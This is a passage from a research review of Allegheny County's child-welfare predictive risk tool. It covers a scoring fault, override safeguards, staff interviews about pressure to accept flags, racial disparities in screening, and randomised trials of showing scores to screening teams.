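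The fault corrupted the model's copy of the data but not the original records. Screeners could still open those records in the Data Warehouse, and they usually read them before generating the score. In the invented case of the hungry eight-year-old, the screener had already found two earlier referrals and the father's time in jail. If the software had counted all of these as zero and shown a 5, she would have had good reason to doubt the score. She had also spoken to the school counsellor, whose account the model did not use.

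A score that is too high is harder to recognise than one that is too low. The model draws on hundreds of pieces of information, so a screener who sees a 19 after reading an unremarkable file may assume she has overlooked something. She is also unlikely to guess that the software has lost a record that would have lowered the score. This may partly explain why staff adjusted more for low scores than for high ones.

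The screen showed staff the score but not the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the data might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have seen "earlier referrals: 0" when the file listed many. But a busy screener might have trusted the display and never opened the file.

Staff could doubt one score without realising that the whole system was faulty. In early 2017 most screeners told evaluators that they at least occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, and the county provided a way to report them, yet the fault lasted another two years. A screener can handle one odd score by making a sensible decision about that family, but someone has to collect many such reports to detect a broken query.

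### Whether experience helped

Many of the screeners in 2016 had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who learned the job with the tool would do as well without it. To test this, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's launch. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300. The other 49 were mostly temporary workers.

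Senior screeners sent more families to investigators than junior screeners did. When the displayed score was 13, which was about average, junior screeners were roughly 6 percentage points less likely to screen in a similar referral. They also followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of a screen-in by 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior screeners.

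Despite this, the groups responded almost identically to scores that were too low. Among referrals without a flag, screen-ins were higher by about 14 points for senior and temporary screeners and 15 points for junior ones when the score was too low. When a flagged referral's score was too high, supervisors seemed to approve fewer screen-ins, by about 5 points, if a senior screener had handled the case. Experienced screeners may have argued better against a bad flag, but the differences between the groups were too uncertain to support this.

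The results suggest that new staff could compensate for wrong scores as well as experienced staff could. But supervisors make the final decisions, so a careful supervisor could hide differences between her screeners. Junior screeners also worked alongside colleagues who had done the job before the tool and could teach them how to read a file. Cheng and Chouldechova warn that agencies with high turnover could lose this knowledge. The two researchers did not judge which group made better decisions, because they had no reliable measure of which children were in danger.

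### Two wrong scores with different safeguards

Suppose the software shows a placement score of 19 for a family whose correct score is 12. The rule applies, so the default is to investigate. The screener has found little in the file, and the caller describes a single missed medical appointment. The screener tells the supervisor, who uses the override as the county intended and writes down why. The family avoids a needless visit, and whoever reviews overrides can see that the score did not match the records.

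Suppose another family's placement score shows as 12 when it should be 19. The caller is vague, and the screener has four other referrals waiting. No flag appears, so the default is not to investigate, and no one has to justify leaving a high-risk family without a visit. The supervisor still makes the usual screening decision and may notice the danger if she reads the file carefully. If she misses it, the referral closes, and the review of overrides won't catch the mistake because there was no override.

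The rule therefore depends on the score itself to trigger a check. It can prompt staff to review a score that is wrongly high, but not one that is wrongly low. During the fault, 98 percent of the errors that affected flags (1,958 of 1,999) were wrongly low scores, so the written override, the county's main safeguard against a bad score, did not apply to them.

Staff screened out about 23 percent of the referrals whose correct score called for a flag, at much the same rate whether or not they saw one. At that rate, staff closed an estimated 450 of the 1,958 high-risk referrals with missing flags over 17 months, without the justification that the rule should have required. The similar rates suggest that the missing flags did not greatly change how many families staff investigated, but staff might not have closed the same 450 referrals if they had been made to explain each one.

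A safeguard against falsely low scores has to depend on something other than the score. The county's automatic home visit for children aged three or younger depends on age, which a broken query about a father's jail record doesn't affect. The county's rule for families with repeated referrals could also have served as a safeguard, but the county dropped it in October 2019. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged screen-outs would also help.

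### Errors that fell unevenly by race

Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault was more likely to make the shown score too high for referrals involving White children, and tended to make it too low for those involving Black children. At the same shown score, staff screened in Black children's referrals about 3.5 percentage points more often. This gap almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for the direction of the error. The apparently harsher treatment of Black families was largely staff responding to families whose correct scores were higher. This doesn't rule out bias in the records used to calculate the correct scores.

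De-Arteaga and colleagues' re-analysis found a 9-point gap in screen-in rates between referrals with and without a Black child, both before and after the launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed, but they covered a different period and defined the groups differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues also estimated that the gap would have been 15 points if the county had investigated only the referrals with the highest displayed scores. By that measure, human discretion kept the gap smaller than it would have been under the faulty scores alone.

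### What carries over to the redesigned tool

The correct scores used in these studies stop at July 2018, before the county introduced the high-risk and low-risk protocols. The studies therefore test how staff treated wrong scores and mandatory labels that were fairly new to them, not how they would treat a wrong notice from the current tool.

Several later changes could make errors harder to catch. The protocols hide the score, so a screener can no longer notice that a family with a 19 has a file with little in it. A falsely low score is also more dangerous under the low-risk protocol, because a family wrongly scored 12 could now get a recommendation to close the referral, whereas the first version set no default for that score. Supervisors also override the high-risk protocol about half as often as they overrode the old label, although nobody has measured whether they became less likely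 to reject wrong flags in particular.

Decisions have followed the displayed score more closely since the repair. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data for February to December 2019, each extra point was associated with a 1.9 percentage point increase in the chance of a screen-in, compared with 0.6 points while the fault lasted. Staff may have come to rely on the tool more, but a repaired score should also agree more often with what a careful screener finds in the file, and the new protocols also steer decisions toward the score at both ends of the scale.

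The county has tried to make another fault of this kind less likely. For the redesign, it created new variables only where it expected them to matter and wrote rules to spot implausible values. In 2019 it was also building a system to alert analysts when incoming data changed sharply. Such alerts would be well suited to catching a fault that turns thousands of records into zeros, because the totals change noticeably even when each family's score looks believable. They would be much less useful for catching a single outdated record, which only someone who reads that family's file is likely to notice.

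## What screeners and supervisors say about following or overriding the score

Reading a family's file protects against a bad score only if staff form their own view and feel free to act on it. Records of past decisions can't show whether they do, because a supervisor who agrees with a flag and one who gives in to it both screen the referral in, so researchers have questioned hotline staff and watched them work. Most staff described making up their own minds, but some said they had approved flags against their judgment because they believed managers were watching how often they overrode the tool.

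### Early surveys of call screeners

The earliest record of screeners' and supervisors' views is in Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation by a consulting firm the county hired. The firm surveyed 16 of the 21 call screeners in September 2016 and 18 in spring 2017. It interviewed eight supervisors just before the tool's launch, but neither survey included supervisors, who make the final decisions.

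In the second survey, half of the 18 screeners were confident that the tool could accurately assess risk. One who lacked confidence pointed out that it could not take into account that a family was getting help and improving. Fifteen had at least occasionally seen a score that seemed wrong, and the software was in fact still miscalculating most scores.

The firm also asked how often screeners used the score to inform their recommendations:

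| Answer | September 2016 | Spring 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 | 2 |
| Almost always | 4 | 5 |
| Sometimes | 4 | 6 |
| Rarely | 4 | 4 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

The share who always used the score fell from 19 to 11 percent, but that is a difference of one person. More importantly, the question excluded referrals that fell under the mandatory screen-in rule.

Hornby Zeller Associates suggested that the county set a target for use of the tool, for example that 85 percent of screeners report using it always or almost always by the end of March 2018, up from 39 percent in spring 2017. Such a target would encourage staff to consult the score, but a screener who followed a wrong score would also count toward meeting it.

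When a score looked wrong, nine screeners said they told a supervisor and three said they went back to the records. Eleven of the 18 rarely or never searched the county's records more thoroughly after seeing a high score. The main reason they gave was that they had already done so. That may not be true of all of them, because before the launch some screeners had told the firm that they searched the Data Warehouse for fewer than half of their reports. Another screener saw no need to search again because the score already reflected whatever the software had found. A screener who relied on the score in this way would have missed the fault that turned records into zeros.

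### Recommendations made before the score appeared

Three screeners who did not use the score said they had decided on a recommendation before running the tool. The software encouraged this order, because screeners had to rate the family's risk and safety themselves and those ratings locked once they had seen the score. One screener wanted to be able to change the ratings afterwards.

Locking the screener's rating before she sees the score gives the supervisor a second opinion that the score has not influenced. A screener who sees a score of 19 before forming a view may interpret everything in the file as a sign of danger. But the lock also prevents her from revising her rating if the score leads her to notice something she had missed.

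In late 2017, overloaded screeners were sorting calls before they ran the tool, so the score came far too late. If a call they had set aside then got a high-risk score, the default could still lead to an investigation, but a child in danger might already have waited a week or two. A supervisor who wrote an override at that point would have been defending a judgment staff had made days earlier, although the rule was meant to make them reconsider before closing the referral.

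The sorting also removed the safeguard when staff most needed it. Overloaded screeners are more likely to rely on how a call sounds, while the flag is partly meant to catch families whose records are more alarming than the call.

### Guessing how the model works

Researchers visited the hotline again in July 2021, when staff had been using the redesigned tool for more than two years. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool. They also watched two of the supervisors make 14 decisions in a total of 90 minutes, or about one every six minutes. That may be enough time to read a well-prepared report, but it leaves little time to investigate a doubtful score.

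Seventeen of 18 screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates in 2017 that they understood what the score predicted, but Kawakami and colleagues later found that most staff knew very little about how the model produced it. Both findings can be true, because a screener may know that the score predicts placement without knowing which records raise it. The county deliberately gave staff few details to prevent them from adjusting the data to get the score they wanted.

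Screeners tried to work out the score for themselves by informally betting on it before they ran the tool, and their predictions were often accurate. Virginia Eubanks had observed something similar for her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), an early critical account of the tool. Predicting the score can help a screener spot a strange result. But if she has learned to expect a score of 19 whenever a family has a long history, she may stop asking whether that history matters to the present call.

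Some staff experimented by calculating the score with and without a particular relative. One screener described a mother with no child-protection history whose referral became an automatic screen-in after staff added the father, who had children in other families with long records.

Staff were wrong about some of the things that affect the score. They thought that having more people on a referral raised it, which is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but having more children lowers it. Large families may still score high, as staff believed, because the highest-scoring child determines the result for the whole household. Some staff also thought that public benefits raised scores, although the county had removed those records from the model in 2018. One screener said that the current allegations made no difference, then saw a score rise after adding allegations of neglect and drug use.

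These mistakes matter because staff adjust for what they think the model has done. A supervisor who discounts a high score because the family receives benefits, which the model no longer counts, may close a referral that needed a visit.

Staff can also influence the score before it appears. Despite the secrecy meant to prevent this, one participant avoided entering too many allegations when doing so might raise the score unfairly. If that kept a family's score below 18, the county would have no flag, written reason or override to review.

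### The facts that led staff to disagree

Screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that their decisions depended mainly on the details of the allegation and the family's circumstances. Screeners usually learned these details first, because they spoke to the callers. In one case, a screener believed a score was high mainly because the referral included the child's father. She knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and there was no other sign of immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, whom the model did not take into account, and staff screened the referral in.

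*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes further cases, apparently from the same visits and 13 people. One screener saw no use in investigating a family whose child was already in custody, so she wanted to close the referral, which had scored 20. Another recommended investigating a mother of four whose family scored 11. The caller had alleged drug use and neglect, one child had recently missed school, and some of the children had serious dental problems. The screener said one or two of these concerns alone would not have been enough.

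A third screener decided to screen in a referral under the low-risk protocol because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental-health medicine and there had been a similar report before. Disagreement with the tool led to more investigations in some of these cases and fewer in others.

The supervisors' examples were more often about how much weight to give a family's history. One said the tool tended to give high scores to families with many referrals without accounting for the whole story. Screeners made the same complaint about separated parents who repeatedly report each other. Another supervisor objected to high scores for teenagers reported only for truancy, because she did not think missing school put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk.

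The father in jail is the clearest example of a correction, because staff knew something that made his record much less relevant. The truancy example is less convincing, because the redesigned model already accounts for the type of allegation, and because older children with high scores can be in danger for other reasons.

Many disagreements were about what a screening decision is for. Staff looked for immediate danger, such as a child left alone or a home without food, while the model predicts placement within two years. Some thought the longer-term prediction was useful but didn't know how to combine it with their own assessment. Others thought it had little to do with the screening decision, and so disagreed with the county's view that long-term risk is a reason to investigate now.

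Neither research team tracked what happened to the children in these families. The examples show that staff had reasons for disagreeing, but not how often those reasons led to better decisions.

### What the score alone would have decided

Cheng and colleagues also used county records to estimate what would have happened if the score had decided every case. Their rule screened in children on referrals scoring 15 or more and closed the rest. They applied it to correctly calculated scores for GPS referrals from August 2016 to May 2018, leaving out families with open cases. They chose 15 because the tool labelled scores of 15 and above as high, and the rule would have screened in roughly as many children as staff did.

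In April 2022 the county sent the researchers cleaner data and advised them to select the referrals differently. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. The first three columns of figures below come from the new analysis:

| How the decision is made | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points | Gap in the first analysis |
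|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Score alone, cut-off at 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Score alone, mandatory screen-ins only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 | 14.4 |

In both analyses, the gap between Black and white children was about 11 points smaller under staff's decisions than under the hypothetical rule with a cut-off at 15.

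The size of this difference depends on the cut-off. In the new analysis, the rule would have screened in about 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while staff screened in 47 percent, so the two rates no longer match as the researchers intended. In the first analysis, a cut-off of 15 produced nearly the largest gap of any they tried. But the main finding does not depend on choosing 15, because staff's decisions produced a smaller gap than the score alone at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

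In the first analysis, the 11-point reduction in the gap came from overrides in both directions. Children whom the rule would have screened in but staff screened out made up 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children, which narrowed the gap by 4.7 points. Children whom the rule would have screened out but staff screened in made up 13.1 percent of all Black children and about 19.4 percent of all white children, which narrowed it by another 6.3 points. (The paper prints 29.5 percent for the last figure, but its own totals imply 19.4.) More than half of the reduction therefore came from investigating white families with lower scores rather than from rejecting high scores for Black families.

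The racial gap could have shrunk even if staff had not used good judgment. If they had followed the rule for 45 percent of children and tossed a coin for the other 55 percent, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to 9 on average, because the results of the coin tosses would not have depended on race. Staff's responses to miscalculated scores are better evidence that they knew something about the families. The gap under the score alone may also partly reflect real differences in children's needs, which Cheng and colleagues did not try to separate from unfair treatment.

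The accuracy comparison was much less stable. The researchers counted a screen-in as correct if the child was removed within two years or referred again within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the new analysis, staff were right for 50.4 percent and the score alone for 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

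### Why the gap narrowed

Six screeners and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families with long public records too high and those without them too low. They pointed out that a parent who sees a private therapist has fewer records in county data. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account from a University of Minnesota research group, describes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the family's current situation. Earlier research suggests that Black families have more contact with public services and the courts, so discounting such records could narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it.

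One supervisor described the narrower gap as "not the intention, just the outcome." Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race. Five screeners considered race to allow for bias in who gets reported and in the resulting records. One of them dismissed many reports on Black families as bogus. Knowing about this bias may help screeners question weak reports, but it could also lead them to dismiss true ones.

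These explanations call for caution because staff were speaking in 2021 about decisions made from 2016 to 2018, when they used an earlier version of the tool. The researchers had also shown them figures on the racial gap before asking for their thoughts, so staff were explaining a result that reflected well on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some support from decision records, where they found that how readily staff followed the score did not differ by race in a way that would have added to earlier injustice.

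Cheng and colleagues credit staff with reducing the disparity, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool. Both can be right because they use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compare the decisions staff made using the tool with the decisions that would follow from the score alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues call that baseline theoretical, since the county has always left the decision to people. Their own baseline is the decisions staff made before they had the tool.

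In the new analysis, the gap was 17.9 points for the score alone, 7.8 for staff before the tool and 7.1 for staff with it. Staff with the tool had the smallest gap, though it was only slightly smaller than before in these unadjusted figures. A score that would produce a large gap on its own can still reduce the gap in people's decisions, since it might lead a supervisor to take a white family's alarming history as seriously as she already takes a Black family's.

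### Pressure to accept the flag

All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that the score helped when they were unsure. One supervisor said that a high score could settle a doubtful case in favour of investigation. Scores from 10 to 14 were much less useful, and staff generally disregarded them. One screener usually followed the tool more when in a hurry. A heavy workload can lead staff to rely on the score too much, or to run it too late, as in 2017.

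Staff may also underestimate the score's influence. One screener said that the score had never changed her recommendation. The researchers then watched her switch from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score, saying that she had to recommend screening in. The score was not high enough to trigger the default, so she was treating it as binding when it was not. This is only one observation, but it casts doubt on similar claims by her colleagues.

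Several screeners and supervisors described pressure from management over flagged referrals. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. They did not know of an official limit, but felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. One supervisor believed someone was checking that staff assigned most high-risk referrals for investigation.

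Some participants said they sometimes accepted a flag against their own judgment. One, evidently a supervisor, described screeners asking whether they had to assign a referral when the allegation was minor and they saw no safety concern. The supervisor would talk it through with them, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool." Workers who do this rubber-stamp the flag while believing it is wrong, so automation bias is not the cause, and a better explanation of the model would not solve the problem.

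Screeners and supervisors face different pressures. Screeners can recommend a decision but cannot make it, and one told Cheng and colleagues that she had very limited power. To close a flagged referral, she has to persuade a supervisor, who must justify the override in writing and whose overrides the county counts. Another screener suspected that supervisors who followed the score over screeners' recommendations were doing what management wanted. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare*, which reports interviews and focus groups at two county agencies, also suggests that people's roles affect how useful they find such tools.

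Supervisors also face pressure to screen in fewer families. One told Kawakami and colleagues that investigators complained about visits that seemed unnecessary, including some she had ordered under the high-risk protocol against her own judgment. She found it hard to explain these decisions because investigators don't see the score. The researchers watched her close a referral that scored 13, partly to avoid adding to the investigators' workload, a reason unrelated to the danger to the child.

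The written reason for an override was meant to make supervisors think carefully and to alert the county to possible errors in the score. Staff found it tedious, and Kawakami and colleagues concluded that some may accept a flag to avoid the extra work. One supervisor usually received no sign that anyone had read her explanations. Others who sent feedback said the replies mostly explained why the score was right, and some stopped sending it. If supervisors expect no one to act on their reasons, they have little cause to describe possible errors in detail, and the county loses information that could help it find them.

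Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, which fits the fall in overrides after the 2018 redesign. Pressure may have contributed to that fall, but the interviews can't show how much.

The evidence of pressure comes from a small group of volunteers. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, and those most worried about managers may have said less. The researchers did not identify who said some of the sensitive quotations, which protected staff but means readers cannot count how many supervisors had approved flags they disagreed with. The researchers also do not give the analytics team's account of the meetings, which may have been held to check that staff were not ignoring serious histories.

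The county could use its own records to test whether the meetings affect overrides. If overrides regularly fell in the days after a meeting and then rose again, while the mix of referrals stayed the same, the meetings would be the likely cause. The county could also ask supervisors to record privately whether they agreed with each flag before making the official decision. Comparing these private answers with the official decisions would show how often supervisors approved an investigation they thought unnecessary.

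## What randomised experiments show

Staff can only guess what they would have decided without a score, and comparing different years mixes the score's effect with everything else that changed. A randomised trial avoids both problems because chance determines which families' scores staff see. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial in a Colorado county with a tool much like Allegheny's. No score there triggered a default decision, so the trial measured the effect of showing staff the scores but not the effect of a mandatory screen-in rule.

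### Teams that could consult a score

In the Colorado county, three or four teams meet each weekday morning to review new referrals. Each team has about six members, with at least one supervisor leading it. They discuss each family until they all agree on what to do, which takes about 20 minutes on average. About 170 workers took part during the trial, and they screened in roughly 30 percent of referrals.

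Vaithianathan and colleagues, who built the Allegheny tool, also built this one. It predicts the same outcome on the same scale, mostly from the family's past contact with the agency, and does not use the current allegation. After a team heard the allegation read aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen listed every child's score, displayed the highest most prominently, and showed how often children with each score were later removed from home (14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at 20). Allegheny's high-risk notice shows neither the scores nor the removal rates.

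Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require it, and trained them not to base decisions on the score alone. Teams did not have to justify screening out a family that scored 20.

The trial randomly assigned each household, when it first appeared, to have its scores shown to teams or hidden from them, and kept it in that group until the trial ended. Many families are referred repeatedly, and randomising again at each referral would eventually have put most of them in the group with visible scores. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams wrote down the score for at least 73 percent of the children whose scores they could see.

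The randomisation had faults. The software overwrote the original assignment of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. A repair in March 2021 then moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. When no mother was listed, the software also assigned each sibling separately and showed the scores if any sibling was assigned to the group with scores, so three such siblings had a one-in-eight chance of staying in the comparison group instead of one in two. The researchers adjusted for this, and the two groups were similar on the characteristics they checked.

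### Fewer signs of harm, with wide margins

Teams with the score did not investigate more families. In one analysis, the screen-in rate differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills combined six counts from hospital records, including urgent admissions, injuries and visits related to drugs or alcohol, into an index measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much children differ from one another. The p-value in this table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect:

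| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (average) | −0.050 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points | 0.004 |

Children whom a court removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, and the average improvement was about a ninth of that difference.

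The paper's results table and conclusion give a 21 percent fall in injuries, but its abstract gives 29 percent. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The researchers chose the six hospital measures before the trial but not how to combine them, and they had not planned to look at the worst 1 percent. Other ways of combining the measures gave similar results, some slightly weaker. If none of the 80 children who switched groups had harmful visits, the improvement in the index would shrink to 0.041 and its p-value would rise to 0.101. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that access to a score protected some children, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

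Later referrals and removals did not measurably change, but the trial was too small to detect even large effects on removals. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein led the research programme that supported the trial, but Grimon and Mills, who carried out the evaluation, did not develop the tool.

The results on race are based on data from only 170 Black children. Without the score, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child than another child. The gap was 13 points smaller with the score, but the margin of error ranges from a 34-point reduction to an 8-point increase.

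The gap narrowed most among children with below-median scores, from about 43 points to 2 in the main regression, though some of the groups behind those figures contain as few as 23 children. The analysis planned before the trial used the full 1-to-20 score, and in that analysis the narrowing was not statistically clear. Among children with above-median scores, the regression implies a gap of about 11 points with or without the tool. In Allegheny, the lasting reduction came at the top of the scale, where the default applies. One possible explanation for the difference is that information mainly helps staff close low-risk referrals, while a default mainly changes decisions on high-risk ones, but the Colorado groups are too small to establish this.

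### Helping teams that did not follow the score

Although the score predicts harm, teams screened in high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, whether or not they could see it. One reason is that a team legally needs grounds in the current allegation to investigate, however long the family's history. Another is that the agency already knew many of the high-scoring families. In the previous year, it had investigated 30 percent of the children with a score of 20, and another visit might have added little.

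In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that teams with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring families. That result disappeared after they removed 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

Seeing the score did not change how many investigations teams opened, but it seems to have changed which families they chose. The best evidence is that screened-out children later suffered less harm when the team had seen the score, by 0.060 standard deviations, though the result is only marginally significant. An investigation can't explain this difference, because the agency did not investigate these children after that referral. The most likely explanation is that teams who saw the score screened out safer children. Among the children who were investigated, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent when the team had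 seen the score and 6 percent when it had not.

Grimon and Mills argue that the score summarised the family's history and so freed the team to think about the call. They express this in a simple model. Let r be a child's true risk and m the team's impression of it, which equals r plus some error. A sensible team does not take its impression at face value, but moves it towards the average risk, α:

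estimated risk = (1 − γ) × α + γ × m

γ = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of the error)

Suppose average risk is 20 and the team's impression of one child is 60. If the variance of the error in that impression is three times that of true risk, the weight on the impression, γ, is 0.25 and the team should estimate 30. If the score helps the team misread fewer files and the two variances become equal, γ rises to 0.5 and the estimate becomes 40. The team does not copy the score in either case, but the score's help gives it better reason to trust its own impression of the family, whether alarming or reassuring.

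The model assumes that the score reduces error, so it can't be evidence that the score did so. The teams' notes provide some evidence. With the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by about 4 percentage points from 59 percent, and the share with words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", rose by about 4 points from 65 percent. The reduction in harm was also concentrated in referrals whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as question marks. Both findings fit the explanation, but a note is only a partial record of a conversation. Grimon and Mills could not rule out that seeing any number reminded teams to consider the family's history.

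### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, because state law does not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if, among the children whose scores teams had not seen, the 30 percent with the highest scores had been investigated.

When the algorithm would have made the same decision as the team, the researchers used the child's actual outcome for both. When only the team had investigated, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. When only the algorithm would have investigated, the researchers tried a range of values for how much a visit might have helped.

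Even with the favourable assumption, children did slightly better under teams with the score than under the algorithm alone, unless a visit reduced harm by at least one standard deviation, about twice the difference between removed children and others. This gap was not statistically significant. There was a clearer difference in who would have been investigated, as the algorithm alone would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without a score did, with no sign that these children would have benefited more.

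Grimon and Mills also considered a mandatory screen-in rule like Allegheny's. When teams could not see the score, children with a score of 20 whom they screened out later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule might have caught children the teams were missing. When teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference). Grimon and Mills conclude that showing teams the score had already achieved most of the benefit a mandatory rule could offer, and that a rule would add investigations for little benefit.

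That is a reasonable inference for a county with Colorado's teams, but no family in the trial was subject to a mandatory rule. The calculation measures the harm to children whom nobody visited but doesn't show how much of it a visit would have prevented. It also assumes that the rule would add some investigations without changing the rest of the team's work. A team might discuss a flagged family less carefully because the decision seemed already made, or more carefully because it would have to justify screening the family out.

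Allegheny's supervisors may also miss more because they decide without five colleagues to raise doubts. The comparison of children just above and below Allegheny's cut-off suggests that the county's rule prevented some injuries. Both results may be right for their own counties.

### Other field evidence on showing a score

A second randomised trial found that staff did respond to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records for some referrals but not others. When supervisors had the score, more of the highest-risk children entered foster care or received services, little changed for lower-risk children, and later referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial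 disparities widened.

Some of the fall in later referrals may be a direct result of the placements, since a child who no longer lives at home is less likely to be reported for what happens there. The trial randomised access to the score, so it does not measure the effect of adding a flag to a score that supervisors can already see.

An effect may also fade once the tool is no longer new. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large western county where the software happened to show screening teams the scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they found that teams with access to scores screened in fewer low-risk referrals but did not change their decisions on higher-risk ones, and that the effect weakened over time. Families were not randomly assigned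 to mornings or afternoons, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it suggests that a trial lasting a few months could overstate a tool's long-term effect.

### Testing the parts of the safeguard separately

An experiment can change one part of a rule like Allegheny's, such as the default or the requirement to give a written reason, and hold the others fixed. This is much easier with volunteers than on a working hotline.

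*Think Before You Accept* (2026) has the cleanest design for testing the effect of requiring a written reason. Students accepted or rejected each of eight writing suggestions from an AI system, some of them flawed. Of the students who finished, 64 were randomly assigned to write a brief justification for every decision and 65 to decide without one. Both groups had to consider the suggestions one at a time, so a difference between them can be attributed to writing the justifications.

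The students had to justify accepting a suggestion as well as rejecting one, so the requirement did not make either choice easier than the other. Even if it helped them a lot, that would not show that Allegheny's one-sided requirement improves decisions. Students who accepted a bad suggestion also didn't have to worry about a child's death or a monthly meeting about overrides.

People seem more willing to use an algorithm when they are free to refuse its advice. In the laboratory market studied in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants set prices in competition with one another over five rounds. Before each round, they chose whether to use an algorithm. In one version of the experiment the algorithm only recommended a price, and in the other it set the price. Adoption was about 29 percentage points higher when the algorithm only recommended, and the gap widened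 by about 3 points a round.

This evidence supports Allegheny County's decision to let supervisors override the flag, if the aim is to keep staff from rejecting the tool altogether. It is weaker evidence of whether staff will refuse bad advice, because choosing to receive a recommendation is different from following it. Allegheny's staff also can't opt out of the score and aren't paid more for using it better.

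Studies of predictions about criminal defendants are closer to case screening. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so they did not simply copy the advice.

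The same review reports that judges in real courts also often depart from recommendations, though probably for different reasons than volunteers do. A volunteer may trust her own guess, while a judge or supervisor may know facts that the algorithm lacks, or may fear being blamed for one kind of mistake. Unlike a preset default, advice also leaves the person to make the decision, so the 7 percent figure is a poor guide to how often a default would change a supervisor's decision.

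The Colorado trial comes nearest to testing a second reviewer, because teams made every decision, most of them with four to six members. Harm appeared to fall more when larger teams used the score, but the differences could be due to chance, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. Grimon and Mills also cite experiments in which groups made better or fairer decisions with AI support than individuals did. A second opinion probably helps less in Allegheny, where the supervisor can overrule the screener.

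### A trial that would isolate the rule

A decisive trial would randomise the flag among families with the same score. Suppose two referrals both score 18. Staff see the same number and the same records for each, but chance decides that only one will carry the high-risk notice, the default and the demand for a reason. The effect of the rule at that score is then

average outcome with the flag − average outcome without it

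Both averages must include every child, whether or not staff investigated the family. Comparing only the investigated families would reintroduce selection bias, because supervisors choose which families to investigate.

The high-risk notice currently hides the score, so a trial comparing it with the ordinary screen would change two things at once. The county would have to show the score to both groups or to neither. With enough referrals, it could also randomise the default and the written reason separately, giving four groups, to test whether the reason has any further effect once the default is in place.

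As in Colorado, each household should keep its assignment when it is referred again. But supervisors would see screens both with and without the flag, and a supervisor used to investigating flagged referrals that score 18 might start to investigate unflagged ones with the same score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a related problem, in which judges respond more strongly to a tool when more of their cases include it. If supervisors respond the same way, a trial that flags half of each supervisor's cases could understate the effect of flagging all of them.

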